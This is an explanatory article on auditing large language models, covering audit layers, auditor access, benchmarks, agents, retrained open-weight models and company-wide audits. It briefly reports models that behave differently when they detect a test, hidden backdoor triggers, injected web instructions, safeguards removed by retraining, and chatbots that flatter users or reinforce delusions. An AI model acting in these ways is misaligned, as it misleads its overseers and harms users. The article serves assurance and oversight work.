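# Auditing Large Language Models: What to Examine, When, and Against Which Criteria

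## What an audit is and which choices define it

An audit of a large language model examines the model, a product built on it, or the company behind it. The auditor gathers evidence, judges it against stated requirements and reports the result. A large language model is a program that has learned from very large quantities of text to produce a likely continuation of the text it receives. Chatbots, coding assistants and many other products run on such models.

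Auditing is much older than AI. Accountants audit a company's books, and inspectors audit workplaces for safety. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) traces the auditing of AI to a 2014 article, *Auditing Algorithms*. Researchers later developed procedures for auditing software used in hiring, online search and medical diagnosis, and New York City made independent audits compulsory for companies that use AI to inform employment decisions. Most of the difficulties in auditing a language model arise because it does many jobs, whereas each of those systems did only one.

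### The parts of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) provides the most exact vocabulary for audits. Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor obtains objective evidence and judges how far the audited object meets the audit criteria. ISO wrote the guidelines for management systems, the policies and processes through which an organisation pursues its aims, but allows their use for other audits if the auditors have the right competence.

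The object of an audit is what it examines. Mökander and colleagues allow this to be an AI system, an organisation, a process or any combination of these. ISO's related term, audit scope, also covers the boundaries of the work, including the period under review.

Audit criteria are the requirements that the auditor compares the evidence against. They can come from a law, an industry standard, a contract or the organisation's own policies. Evidence consists of records, statements of fact and other information that is relevant to the criteria and verifiable, so a developer's unsupported assurance that a safety filter works does not qualify. Auditors nearly always work from samples because their time and money are limited, and according to ISO, the confidence a conclusion deserves depends on the quality of the sampling.

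A finding is the result of comparing evidence with the criteria. The conclusion is the auditor's overall judgement after weighing all the findings against the purpose of the audit. An auditor can therefore find a minor breach and still reach a favourable conclusion. Mökander and colleagues' definition also requires the auditor to report the result to the people with a stake in it.

In the same 2023 article, they reduced the design of an audit to three questions: what to audit, when, and against which criteria. They treated who should do the audit and how to make a company act on the findings as separate questions of institutional design.

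### Benchmarks, red teaming and certification

Evaluation and verification are often mistaken for audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the three. It defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification is narrower and confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power used in a training run. An audit is a systematic process for giving other people assurance, and it can include both evaluation and verification.

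A benchmark run is an evaluation in which the tester gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers, usually by machine. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automated evaluations of this kind, often graded by another language model, as one subset of AI evaluation. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise treats automated benchmarking as one type of evaluation. A score of 84% on a medical benchmark is a measurement, and it becomes part of an audit when someone has stated what score the model needs and why that benchmark is a fair test of the requirement.

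In red teaming, people or programs attack a model to find inputs that produce harmful outputs. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less because the attackers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. An auditor may use the results as evidence, but red teaming alone does not define what counts as passing.

A certificate is a formal statement that the audited object met a standard. Certification follows an audit and does not replace it, and many audits end with a report but no certificate. ISO lists certification audits among those that independent outside organisations carry out.

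*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses "audit" for structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific desiderata, which includes much of what developers would call testing. Because definitions vary, a reader who sees the word in a company's announcement has to look for the criteria and evidence behind it.

### How a language model comes into use

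The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, divides AI development into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean the training data. In pre-training, they train the model on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for a particular task.

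In post-training, developers shape the base model's behaviour by training it on chosen examples and by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. They judge outputs using human ratings or, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, automatic checks of the answer. They typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. During training they save versions of the model, called checkpoints. One product name can therefore cover many versions, and an auditor has to know which ones the evidence came from.

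A model still needs other parts before most people can use it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other components. A product may add a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text), filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, tools, and scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and act over many steps). The company that adds these parts is often not the one that trained the model.

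A model is released when people outside the company gain access to it, either through an online service or by downloading its weights, the numbers set during training. Companies use many models internally before releasing them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) uses "internal deployment" to mean that a provider makes a model or system available only within its own organization, temporarily or permanently. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and Anthropic put several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 into provisional internal use during late-stage training.

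*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines internally deployed models by the privileged tasks they do inside a laboratory and rejects the condition that only the developer may have access to them. This wider definition suits auditing better because a model's public release does not show how much autonomy the company gives it in internal work or what controls the company keeps.

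The narrower case of a model that nobody outside the developer has seen also matters. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between AI's power and human control over it. Their fears are not test results, but an audit programme that begins on the day of release would never reach the unreleased models they were worried about.

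### Compliance or risk, before or after

In a compliance audit, the auditor compares the object with requirements fixed in advance. In a risk audit, the auditor asks open-ended questions about what could go wrong and how well the company manages it. The auditor still needs criteria to do more than list concerns, but they are looser. For example, the company should have identified the serious risks and taken reasonable steps against them.

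Mökander and colleagues argued in 2023 that compliance audits alone were unlikely to give adequate assurance about language models, because standards and regulations for the field had yet to emerge and because rules written for a single sector fit badly with a model that people can adapt to almost any sector. The second reason still holds, but the first is now weaker. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and a few jurisdictions have begun to write risk-management practices into law.

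An ex-ante audit takes place before a model is deployed, and an ex-post audit takes place afterward. In an ex-ante audit, the auditor can catch faults before they harm anyone and tell companies that will build on the model which uses suit it, but the evidence comes from tests rather than ordinary use. In an ex-post audit, the auditor can study what happened to real users, though some may already have been harmed.

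When a developer uses a model internally before releasing it, the same audit can be both ex-ante and ex-post. An audit of GPT-4 in the week before its release would have been ex-ante for the public but ex-post for OpenAI's staff, who had had the model for months. Auditors therefore have to state in their report which deployment they mean.

A snapshot audit describes a system at one moment, while in a continuous audit the auditor keeps collecting evidence over time. Mökander and colleagues surveyed the field and found that most AI audits were snapshots. They concluded that audits of language models need some continuous element after deployment. According to Brundage and colleagues, an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because the model, the software around it and users' behaviour all change.

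### What the auditor can see

What an auditor can conclude depends on what the developer lets them examine. Writers classify access differently, but three levels cover most cases: outputs only, the model itself, and the model together with the organisation's records.

An auditor with output-only access, often called black-box access, sends inputs to the system and reads what comes back. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an audit. Queries give concrete evidence about the specific system, work whatever its internal design, and are easy to repeat. The results may not match the system's behaviour in practice, although the paper holds that they are certain to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and a model that detects a test could behave differently.

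Casper and colleagues list further limits. There are so many possible inputs that auditors miss rare failures, including backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model to different behaviour. Auditors also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

White-box access lets an auditor see the model's weights and the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. The auditor can then calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of guessing. The auditor can also look for the mechanism that produces a bad output, or train the model a little further to see whether it has a hidden dangerous ability. Grey-box access covers the many arrangements between black-box and white-box access, such as letting the auditor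 see the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible next word.

The developer's records include training data, documentation, source code, deployment details and the results of internal tests. An auditor can use them to trace a fault to a dataset or to one of the developer's decisions, and to design new tests for whatever the developer did not test. Casper and colleagues call access to these records "outside-the-box" and treat it as separate from access to the weights, and a developer could grant either without the other.

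Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three dimensions of external access, namely access to the model, information about it, and time. They found that outside evaluators often get black-box access, limited information and days rather than weeks. The testing organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have reason to be cautious, since deeper access could leak trade secrets or the weights themselves, but Casper and colleagues argue that an interface can let auditors run their analyses on a model without being able to copy it. Proposed assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, take access into account.

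### Why general-purpose models strain older methods

Older technology audits usually started from a known use. The auditor asked what the system was for, or measured how it had affected people. An auditor of software that reads chest scans can do both. But the developer of a language model has limited information about how it will be used, because other companies will adapt it. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) adds that this division of labour also makes it harder to say who is responsible for harm.

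Mökander and colleagues propose a three-layered approach, with audits of the developer, the model and the application. They consider it a false choice to audit either the model or the finished applications. Some faults, such as those in how training data was sourced, are easier to deal with at the developer than in each product built on the model.

Abilities are also hard to predict. Developers can forecast a model's average training error fairly well, because it falls as a power law in the size of the model or of its training data, but they cannot tell from this forecast which tasks the model will handle. Testing before release removes only part of the uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on pre-release tests do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

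Finally, the system changes after release. A model with fixed weights does not learn from its conversations, but developers fine-tune it again, connect it to new databases and alter the software around it. The problem is worse with openly available models, since anyone can retrain one and upload the result. Mökander and colleagues point out that it then becomes difficult to know which version to audit, and when.

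### One chatbot, four verdicts

Suppose a hospital offers patients a chatbot built from a general-purpose model, a system prompt, a search tool for the hospital's own leaflets, and a filter that blocks any answer containing a drug dose. Nobody changes any of these from January to June. The invented results below come from four audits, and each of the last three differs from the first in one respect.

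| Change from the first audit | Object | Date and evidence | Criterion | Unsafe answers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Whole chatbot | January, 500 questions written by nurses | At most 1% unsafe | 3 (0.6%) | Pass |
| Object | Model without prompt, leaflets or filter | January, same questions | At most 1% unsafe | 40 (8%) | Fail |
| Date | Whole chatbot | June, 500 questions from real patients | At most 1% unsafe | 15 (3%) | Fail |
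| Criterion | Whole chatbot | January, same questions | No unsafe answer | 3 (0.6%) | Fail |

The June result is worse because patients leave out symptoms, misspell drug names and write in languages that the nurses did not try. In the last row, even the evidence is the same as in the first, including the three unsafe answers. The hospital could truthfully advertise that its chatbot had passed an independent audit even if a newspaper had truthfully reported that it failed one.

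## Auditing the developer, the model and the application

The hospital chatbot passed the auditor's test of the whole product but failed the test of the model alone. In 2023, Mökander and colleagues proposed a three-layered approach that combines a governance audit of the company behind the model, a model audit of the model itself, and an application audit of the product built on it. They consider all three necessary, and they expect effective assurance only if the auditors coordinate their work.

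To see which risks each layer of auditing could address, they took six risk areas from earlier work by Weidinger and colleagues. These are discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use, harm to people who trust a human-sounding system too much, and the effects of automation on jobs and the environment.

| Layer | Tasks | Access | Output | Reaches directly | Reaches poorly |
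|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | Review management structures, document development, map responsibilities | Staff, premises, records, training data | Full report to directors; selected evidence for regulators and companies that use the model | Malicious use, leaks of private information | Discrimination, misinformation, misplaced trust |
| Model audit | Find the model's limits and communicate them | Model parameters, training objectives, training data | Report on the model's properties and limits | Leaks of training data, misinformation | Discrimination, private facts inferred about users |
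| Application audit | Check the intended function and the actual impact | Usually inputs, outputs and public documents | Published results, at least in summary; logs of outputs | Discrimination, misplaced trust | Faults in how the developer sourced its data |

### The claims behind the approach

Mökander and colleagues derived the approach from seven claims about what an audit of a language model needs. Two are about the auditor. The audit should be external, because internal auditors may collude with the company or have their advice ignored. It should also be collaborative, because the developer controls access to the model and has much of the expertise. The other five claims are about what the audit should cover and when it should happen.

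Claim 1 is that compliance audits are not enough on their own. The approach therefore assesses the developer and the model mainly through open-ended questions about risk, and the application mainly against fixed requirements, because the application's purpose is known and so are the laws that apply to it. The division is not strict, since a governance auditor also checks whether the developer's documents are complete, which is a compliance question.

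According to claim 4, auditors must examine both the organisation and the technology. Auditors who review only a company's procedures cannot foresee every risk that will appear once people use the system. If they test only the finished system, they can find the results of badly sourced training data, but too late to stop the developer from training on it.

Claim 5 is that technology audits need considerable changes before they work for language models, because two established kinds depend on knowing what a system will be used for. Functionality audits examine the system's purpose, and impact audits examine its effects.

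Claim 6 is therefore that model audits have a key role. A developer who cannot know how others will use a model can still find out where it fails and tell those users. Mökander and colleagues saw this layer as their main addition, because governance and application audits were already well established in software development.

Claim 7 calls for some continuous auditing after deployment, partly because language models can show unexpected abilities. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) note in *LAAF*, a systematic review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, that providers and their customers both keep changing a deployed system, so the public may be using a different version a week after a regulator inspects it.

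### Governance audits

A governance auditor first checks whether the developer's management structures can catch the risks specific to language models. Confirmation bias may keep the company's own quality staff from recognising a critical flaw in work they have supervised.

The second task is to document the model's development, including its intended purpose, design choices, training data and testing procedures. Much of this documentation consists of model cards, which briefly describe a model's abilities and limits, and datasheets, which do the same for datasets. Later auditors can compare the finished system with its stated specification, and the developer can write the intended uses into its licences. Having to justify each design choice also makes trade-offs explicit.

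*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale and Suresh, 2026) proposes a chronological record that shows signs of any tampering. The record links technical events, such as training runs, tests and deployments, with approvals and waivers. An auditor might learn from a model card that a model did badly on a test, and could also learn from this record who decided to release it anyway and when.

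The third task is to map who is responsible for what. Mökander and colleagues illustrate it with a study of commercial software that guessed people's gender from photographs. The software was less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, and the companies quickly improved it after the researchers published their results. The quick improvement suggests that the technology already allowed better results and that the companies had managed the risk badly. A named person with the duty to test for the fault might have prevented it, but the case does not show that a map of responsibilities would have.

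These tasks require the broadest access of the three layers. Mökander and colleagues call it white-box access, which includes staff, premises and internal documents as well as the model's weights, under a confidentiality agreement. The full report goes to the company's directors and usually stays private. A governance auditor can reduce malicious use by checking licences and access controls, and leaks by checking how the company chose its training data and whether its training methods limit memorisation. For discrimination, misinformation and misplaced trust, the audit helps indirectly, through better documentation. The three tasks are a minimum, and an audit of a whole company can cover much more.

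### Model audits and the choice of properties

The model auditor works after the initial training and before anyone adapts the model to a product. Mökander and colleagues describe two ways to assess a model without a known use. The auditor can examine the model's intrinsic properties, such as whether its training data are complete and consistent, but this is expensive for very large datasets. The auditor can also test the model on many possible uses and combine the results. Mökander and colleagues consider the second method more promising for judging performance, although the auditor must then decide how much weight to give each use.

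Nobody can test everything, so they propose three tests for choosing which properties to audit:

- **Social and ethical relevance:** the property has a direct link to a known risk.
- **Predictable transfer:** the property affects the applications that people build on the model in a way the auditor can foresee.
- **Measurability:** auditors can assess the property meaningfully with the tools and methods they have.

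Their four examples are performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness, and these do not pass equally well.

Performance means how well the model does on a range of tasks. It matters because people come to harm when they rely on a system that does its job badly. A model's performance in testing carries over fairly well to applications, since a model that summarises poorly will probably summarise poorly inside a product. Auditors can measure performance with GLUE, a benchmark that combines several language tasks into one score.

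Robustness is how well the model handles unexpected inputs. A model that lacks robustness may fail people unlike those in its training data, and attackers can exploit it. Applications built on the model inherit the weakness unless their builders add a defence. AdvGLUE, a version of GLUE with deliberately misleading inputs, gave auditors a way to measure one kind of robustness. Mökander and colleagues recommend measuring robustness in several ways, because a model can withstand attacks and still serve some groups worse than others.

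They define information security narrowly, as the difficulty of extracting training data from the model. Of their examples, it most clearly passes all three tests: the risk is a breach of privacy, every product built on the model inherits the memorised text with the weights, and a metric called exposure estimates how far a model has memorised rare sequences. To use this metric, the auditor needs the training data as well as the model. A product may also correctly infer private facts about its users, but auditors can check this related risk only by examining the application.

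Truthfulness is clearly relevant, and auditors could measure it with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. It is weaker on transfer because, as Mökander and colleagues warn, a model with a high score may still be untruthful in a specialised field. When they extended the approach to generative AI in 2024, including systems that produce images and sound, they kept the three tests and the other three examples but left out truthfulness. They offered the remaining examples only as illustrations, so the omission is not a formal rejection.

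Unjust discrimination meets the criterion of relevance but not that of measurability. Several benchmarks count how often a model repeats stereotypes, and a model auditor can trace some of these to training data that reflect past injustice. But whether a difference in treatment is unjust depends on the setting and the jurisdiction, so a bank cannot determine from a count of stereotypes whether its loan decisions are lawful. Some statistical definitions of fairness are also mutually exclusive.

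A case in *SafeTune* (2026), which presents software for measuring and repairing safety losses in retrained models, shows how much a general test can miss. Retraining a model on 1,035 loan decisions to make a credit-risk assistant reduced its refusals of generally harmful requests only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts that pressed it to break fair-lending criteria, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the retrained model gave reasons based on attributes such as sex or religion in 96% of answers. The lending percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so the prompt set was probably small. Even so, the original model already refused very few of these prompts, and an auditor who saw only its 91.5% refusal rate on generally harmful requests would have had no reason to suspect this.

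### Application audits

An application audit has two parts. In the first, the functionality audit, the auditor asks whether the product's purpose is lawful and ethical, and whether it fits the uses that the model's developer intended. If the purpose is unlawful, it does not matter how well the model performs. The auditor also checks that the product's builder has allowed for the model's known limits and has not exaggerated what the product can do.

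The impact audit examines how the outputs affect users, groups and the environment, without considering purpose or design. Before deployment, the auditor can run trials in a sandbox, a controlled imitation of the real setting, or use a structured method to anticipate harm. After deployment, the auditor can review outputs periodically or use a program that raises an alarm when they leave a set range. Interviews with users can reveal harms that do not appear in the text of an answer.

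Establishing causes is the hard part. The 2024 extension gives the example of Facebook, where researchers have struggled to determine whether the recommendation algorithms cause political polarisation. Auditing a single chatbot is easier, but the auditor still has to separate the chatbot's influence from other influences on the user.

Application auditors can usually work with inputs, outputs and public documents. Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits of every company that develops and distributes language models, and would use application audits more selectively. They want at least a summary of the results published, and they want application auditors to confirm that the builder has a plan for continuous monitoring and for handling failures.

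### How a finding moves between the layers

Suppose a model auditor finds that the model behind the hospital's chatbot often confuses drugs when a user misspells their names. The auditor records this in the report on the model's limits, and the developer adds it to the model card. The application auditor can then ask the hospital specifically what it has done about misspelled names. The hospital demonstrates a spelling corrector, which works on every example the nurses supplied.

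After deployment, the logs show that patients make mistakes the corrector does not catch. The application auditor sends these logs to the developer, who can retrain the model and revise the card. The governance auditor then checks whether the developer has a procedure for receiving such logs and whether anyone has acted on them. In the 2024 extension by Mökander and colleagues, governance auditors also supply testing procedures to model auditors and lists of intended and prohibited uses to application auditors.

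An application auditor cannot check whether a hospital has allowed for a weakness that the developer never described, and model cards can leave such weaknesses out. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models with openly available weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Of these, 498 had a model card, 376 had safety-specific fields and 106 had a policy on acceptable use. The safety sections often gave a general warning without describing the tests, the failures or the conditions under which safety broke down. More popular models did not have fuller documentation.

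### Limits and later criticism

Mökander and colleagues name three limits of their approach. Tests of a model's properties may lack construct validity, meaning that they may not measure what they are meant to measure. The institutions needed to carry out the audits did not yet exist. And some risks cannot be addressed by any audit of technology. For example, a translator may lose work because a model translates well, and an auditor would find no fault to report. In 2024 they added that any fixed procedure will go out of date as systems become more autonomous, complex and adaptable.

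The benchmarks named in the 2023 paper have aged. GLUE dates from 2018 and TruthfulQA from the early 2020s. The paper noted that critics already faulted tests like GLUE because models quickly reached the level of non-expert humans, which left little room for comparison. It recommended BIG-bench partly because its tasks seemed beyond the models of the time, an advantage that benchmarks soon lose as models improve. An auditor today would need other benchmarks, but the three criteria for choosing properties do not depend on any particular benchmark.

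Chaturvedi and colleagues object that the approach is not mapped onto enacted laws and covers neither cybersecurity nor the differences between sectors. The first objection is accurate, though the EU's AI Act was still a proposal in 2023. The cybersecurity objection is partly unfair, because the examples of robustness and information security cover attacks on the model, though not attacks on the surrounding product, such as a web page with hidden instructions that a browsing assistant then follows. On sectors, Mökander and colleagues suggested adding application audits to existing procedures, such as those for medical devices, but did not work out how.

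A more basic objection is that auditors should examine only applications, since harm happens there. Mökander and colleagues replied that developers are best placed to deal with some faults and remain responsible for taking reasonable precautions at the stages they control. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) revives part of the objection on practical grounds, because companies that rent a model as a service cannot inspect its developer and can see little of the model. The paper borrows the "zero trust" principle from cybersecurity, under which nobody assumes that a component is safe, and moves most of the audit effort to the application, where the users, laws and possible harms are known.

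Pinacho-Davidson keeps the model in the audit. In the first stage, the auditor probes it from outside and grades each weakness by severity. A dangerous answer in an ordinary conversation counts as more severe than one that takes an elaborate attack to produce. In the second stage, the auditor estimates risk by combining these grades with knowledge of the product and its users.

This is sound advice for a customer with no better access, but it does not address the 2023 reply. A hospital may discover that its chatbot reveals private training data, but only the developer can remove that data from the model. Separate audits by thousands of customers would also repeat much of the work. In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, Percy and Garcez (2026) call for more attention to both the supply chain and the monitoring of outcomes, which is closer to the original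 scheme.

### Agents

An agent is a system in which a model plans and uses tools to take actions, such as searching the web or editing files. Its behaviour depends on both the model and the harness, which is the software and instructions that connect the model to those tools. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), an agent evaluation tests the harness as well as the model, and a restrictive harness can make the model seem less capable than it is. This makes it hard to separate a model audit from an application audit.

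*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) measured how one part of the harness, the stored memory about a user, affects which sources a model cites. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, every model received the same ten search results. Hagar changed only the memory and ran 3,000 trials. A single sentence saying that the user liked a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three cited sources. A sentence about a houseplant had no detectable effect.

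Another memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing a false or conspiratorial claim in 54% of answers with this memory, compared with 24% without any memory. The three OpenAI models never cited such an article. An auditor would have had to run each model with the memories to find this difference, because neither the text of the memories nor tests without them would have shown which models would change. Hagar used an open-source harness rather than a commercial product, so the percentages may differ in ChatGPT or Claude.

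Mökander and colleagues warned in 2023 that personalised models would exist in many user-specific versions and be harder to audit in a standard way. The versions in Hagar's experiment raise a similar problem, though they shared the same weights and differed only by a sentence or two of text.

Most public evidence about agents still concerns the models they run on. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents and found only four with safety documentation specific to the agent. They warn that documents covering only the model may falsely reassure regulators and buyers. Nearly all the agents ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a fault in one family could affect many products, which strengthens the case for model audits.

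The application layer is now split between companies. HubSpot, for example, sells a tool that businesses use to build their own agents on OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of the tool, and the businesses using it have no way to inspect the model. Mökander and colleagues considered governance audits for companies that build on models, but rejected them as impractical because there were so many such companies. That reason is weaker for the few large firms whose platforms thousands of businesses use.

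### Models that others retrain

According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), people have retrained many open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counts about 2,700 labelled derivatives of just four small models on Hugging Face.

Retraining on harmless material can also weaken a model's safeguards. SafeTune retrained four open-weight models on ordinary material such as mathematics, programming, and medical or legal text. Of the 16 resulting models, 15 refused fewer harmful requests than their originals. Training on mathematics lowered refusal rates by less than six percentage points. Training on code cut one Llama model's refusal rate from 78% to 14% but left a Qwen model's almost unchanged. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean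 little, unlike the Llama model's 64-point drop.

Refusal of harmful requests therefore does not transfer predictably when somebody retrains the model. Neither the original's test result nor the subject of the new training data predicts how a derivative will behave, so each derivative needs its own test. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that test results varied surprisingly with trivial changes to the retraining. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that conclusions could change with the choice of benchmark or of the program that graded the answers. In the SafeTune experiments, one medical model refused about 80% of requests on one benchmark and 22% on another.

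Releasing a model's weights also makes governance audits less effective. In 2023, Mökander and colleagues noted that these audits make sense while only a few organisations can train and distribute language models. An auditor can visit those organisations, but not the thousands of people who upload retrained versions. The auditor of the original model can still test how easily its safeguards can be removed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires analysing its potential harms after malicious retraining. The auditor of such a model therefore has to test a copy deliberately retrained to be harmful, as well as the version the developer intends to publish.

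## Auditing a company's systems and practices as a whole

Mökander and colleagues' three audits follow one model from its developer to the products that people build on it. But a large developer has many models and products, along with data centres, security teams and procedures for deciding what to release. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to treat the whole company as the most important level of analysis. They limit the proposal to frontier developers, whose systems are no more than a year behind the state of the art, and to models whose weights the developer keeps private. The proposal doesn't cover a hospital that only deploys a chatbot, although they argue that an audit of such an organisation is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model or system.

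Their argument is based on avoiding what they call an abstraction error, in which an auditor examines one part of a company and treats the result as a judgement on the whole. This is an error even if the result for that part is correct. They accept that an audit may focus on one area, as long as the auditor explains how its conclusion relates to the rest of the company.

### Four ways to misjudge a company from one of its parts

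A developer can pass an audit of its safest product while also running a riskier one. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness. Besides its public products, a developer may have research models, preview versions for partners, models retrained for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions. Some customers already receive systems with fewer safeguards. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot reliably refuses to write attack code, while a security contractor uses a version without that restriction. The auditor still wouldn't know what the contractor's staff, or someone with a stolen password, could do with the other version.

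Configuration drift occurs when the settings in use differ from those the auditor examined. They can differ from the start, because most researchers test a chatbot through its API, an interface that lets programs send requests to the model, while most people use the website or app. The company may add instructions, filters and other software to the website or app.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared ChatGPT's behaviour through the API and in the chat interface. They used another model, Kimi K2, to simulate a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Research assistants graded ChatGPT's replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as suggesting outside support. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat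 interface, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 differed less between the two and behaved somewhat worse in the chat interface. Because the difference varied by model, an auditor could not correct API results for the chat interface by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

OpenAI's documentation described both API versions as a way to evaluate the chat models. When the researchers tested one of them again two months later, its behaviour had reversed. They had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and their human graders agreed only moderately, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But the main results held with either person's grades and with GPT-5's.

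*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap across more products. The researchers sent the same prompts from nine benchmarks to the APIs and web interfaces of seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems within seconds of each other. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API. The researchers tried to reproduce the web results by adding system prompts that people had circulated as the products' own, and by changing the API's settings, but neither reliably closed the gap. Part of the gap could come from the API and web interface using different versions of the model. Companies do not generally disclose which checkpoint answers each request, but an auditor with access to the company's records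 could check.

Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Suppose a coding assistant connects a model that did well in chat tests to a tool that reliably deletes whichever files the model names. If the model misunderstands a request to clear out old logs in a chat, the user can ignore the wrong answer, but with the tool, the same misunderstanding can erase the only copy of a database. Brundage and colleagues include the permanent deletion of critical files among the failures that auditors should look for. They add that strong controls can keep a product's risk low even if its model has worrying abilities, so an auditor who tests only the model can overestimate the product's risk as well as underestimate it.

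The remaining error they describe, boundary mismatch, concerns security. A company may protect its public service with user authentication, usage limits and abuse monitoring, but leave the servers that store its model weights less well defended. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without those protections. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken intellectual property related to AI research from at least two frontier developers, and there are probably similar cases that are not public. These thefts may not have included model weights, but an auditor who tests only the public service would miss the weakness that allows either kind of theft.

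Some of these errors do not require an audit of the whole company. A good application audit would test the product that people actually use, with its tools connected, which avoids the mismatch between API and website and may catch the deleted database. But testing a public chatbot will not uncover a special version for one customer or a badly protected store of weights, and these are the stronger reasons for examining the company.

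### Which risks the audit covers

A company-wide audit needs limits, or the auditor would have to examine everything the company does. Brundage and colleagues limit it to risks where the company's action or inaction is directly linked to the harm. They sort these risks into four categories and compare the categories with the policies of developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

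| Risk category | Examples | Company policies | The two state laws | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud | Partly included | Partly included | Fully included |
| Unintended system behaviour | Irreversible mistakes, loss of human control | Partly included | Partly included | Fully included |
| Information security | Theft of weights or user data, sabotage | Fully included | Fully included | Fully included |
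| Harm from human interaction with AI | Emotional dependence, AI-related psychosis, facilitation of self-harm | Partly included | Not included | Partly included |

An auditor who used only the two state laws as criteria would not have to check whether a chatbot makes users dependent or reinforces their delusions, even though companies can influence these harms. In the chat interface, Kirgis and colleagues found three times as much harmful behaviour per turn in ChatGPT-4o as in ChatGPT-5. The comparison of policies and laws is coarse, however, because "partly included" does not show which risks within a category are missing.

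The boundaries between the categories are also debatable. Brundage and colleagues put a system's resistance to human control under unintended behaviour, reasoning that no person intended it. Other classifications list loss of control separately.

To check the list against events, they reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and near-harms involving AI. The categories covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as ones with Waymo's self-driving cars, or caused no very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning. This is reasonable evidence that the list has no large gap among reported incidents, but weaker evidence about harms that rarely get reported, such as an undetected theft of model weights. Full coverage is also easier to achieve with a category as broad as unintended behaviour,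 which fits almost any malfunction.

The database is even less useful for harms that build up slowly across society, because they have no specific date to log. Brundage and colleagues exclude such harms from the design of their list. They mention people losing skills as they leave analysis to AI, general economic transformation, and greater vulnerability to power cuts as more of the economy depends on AI.

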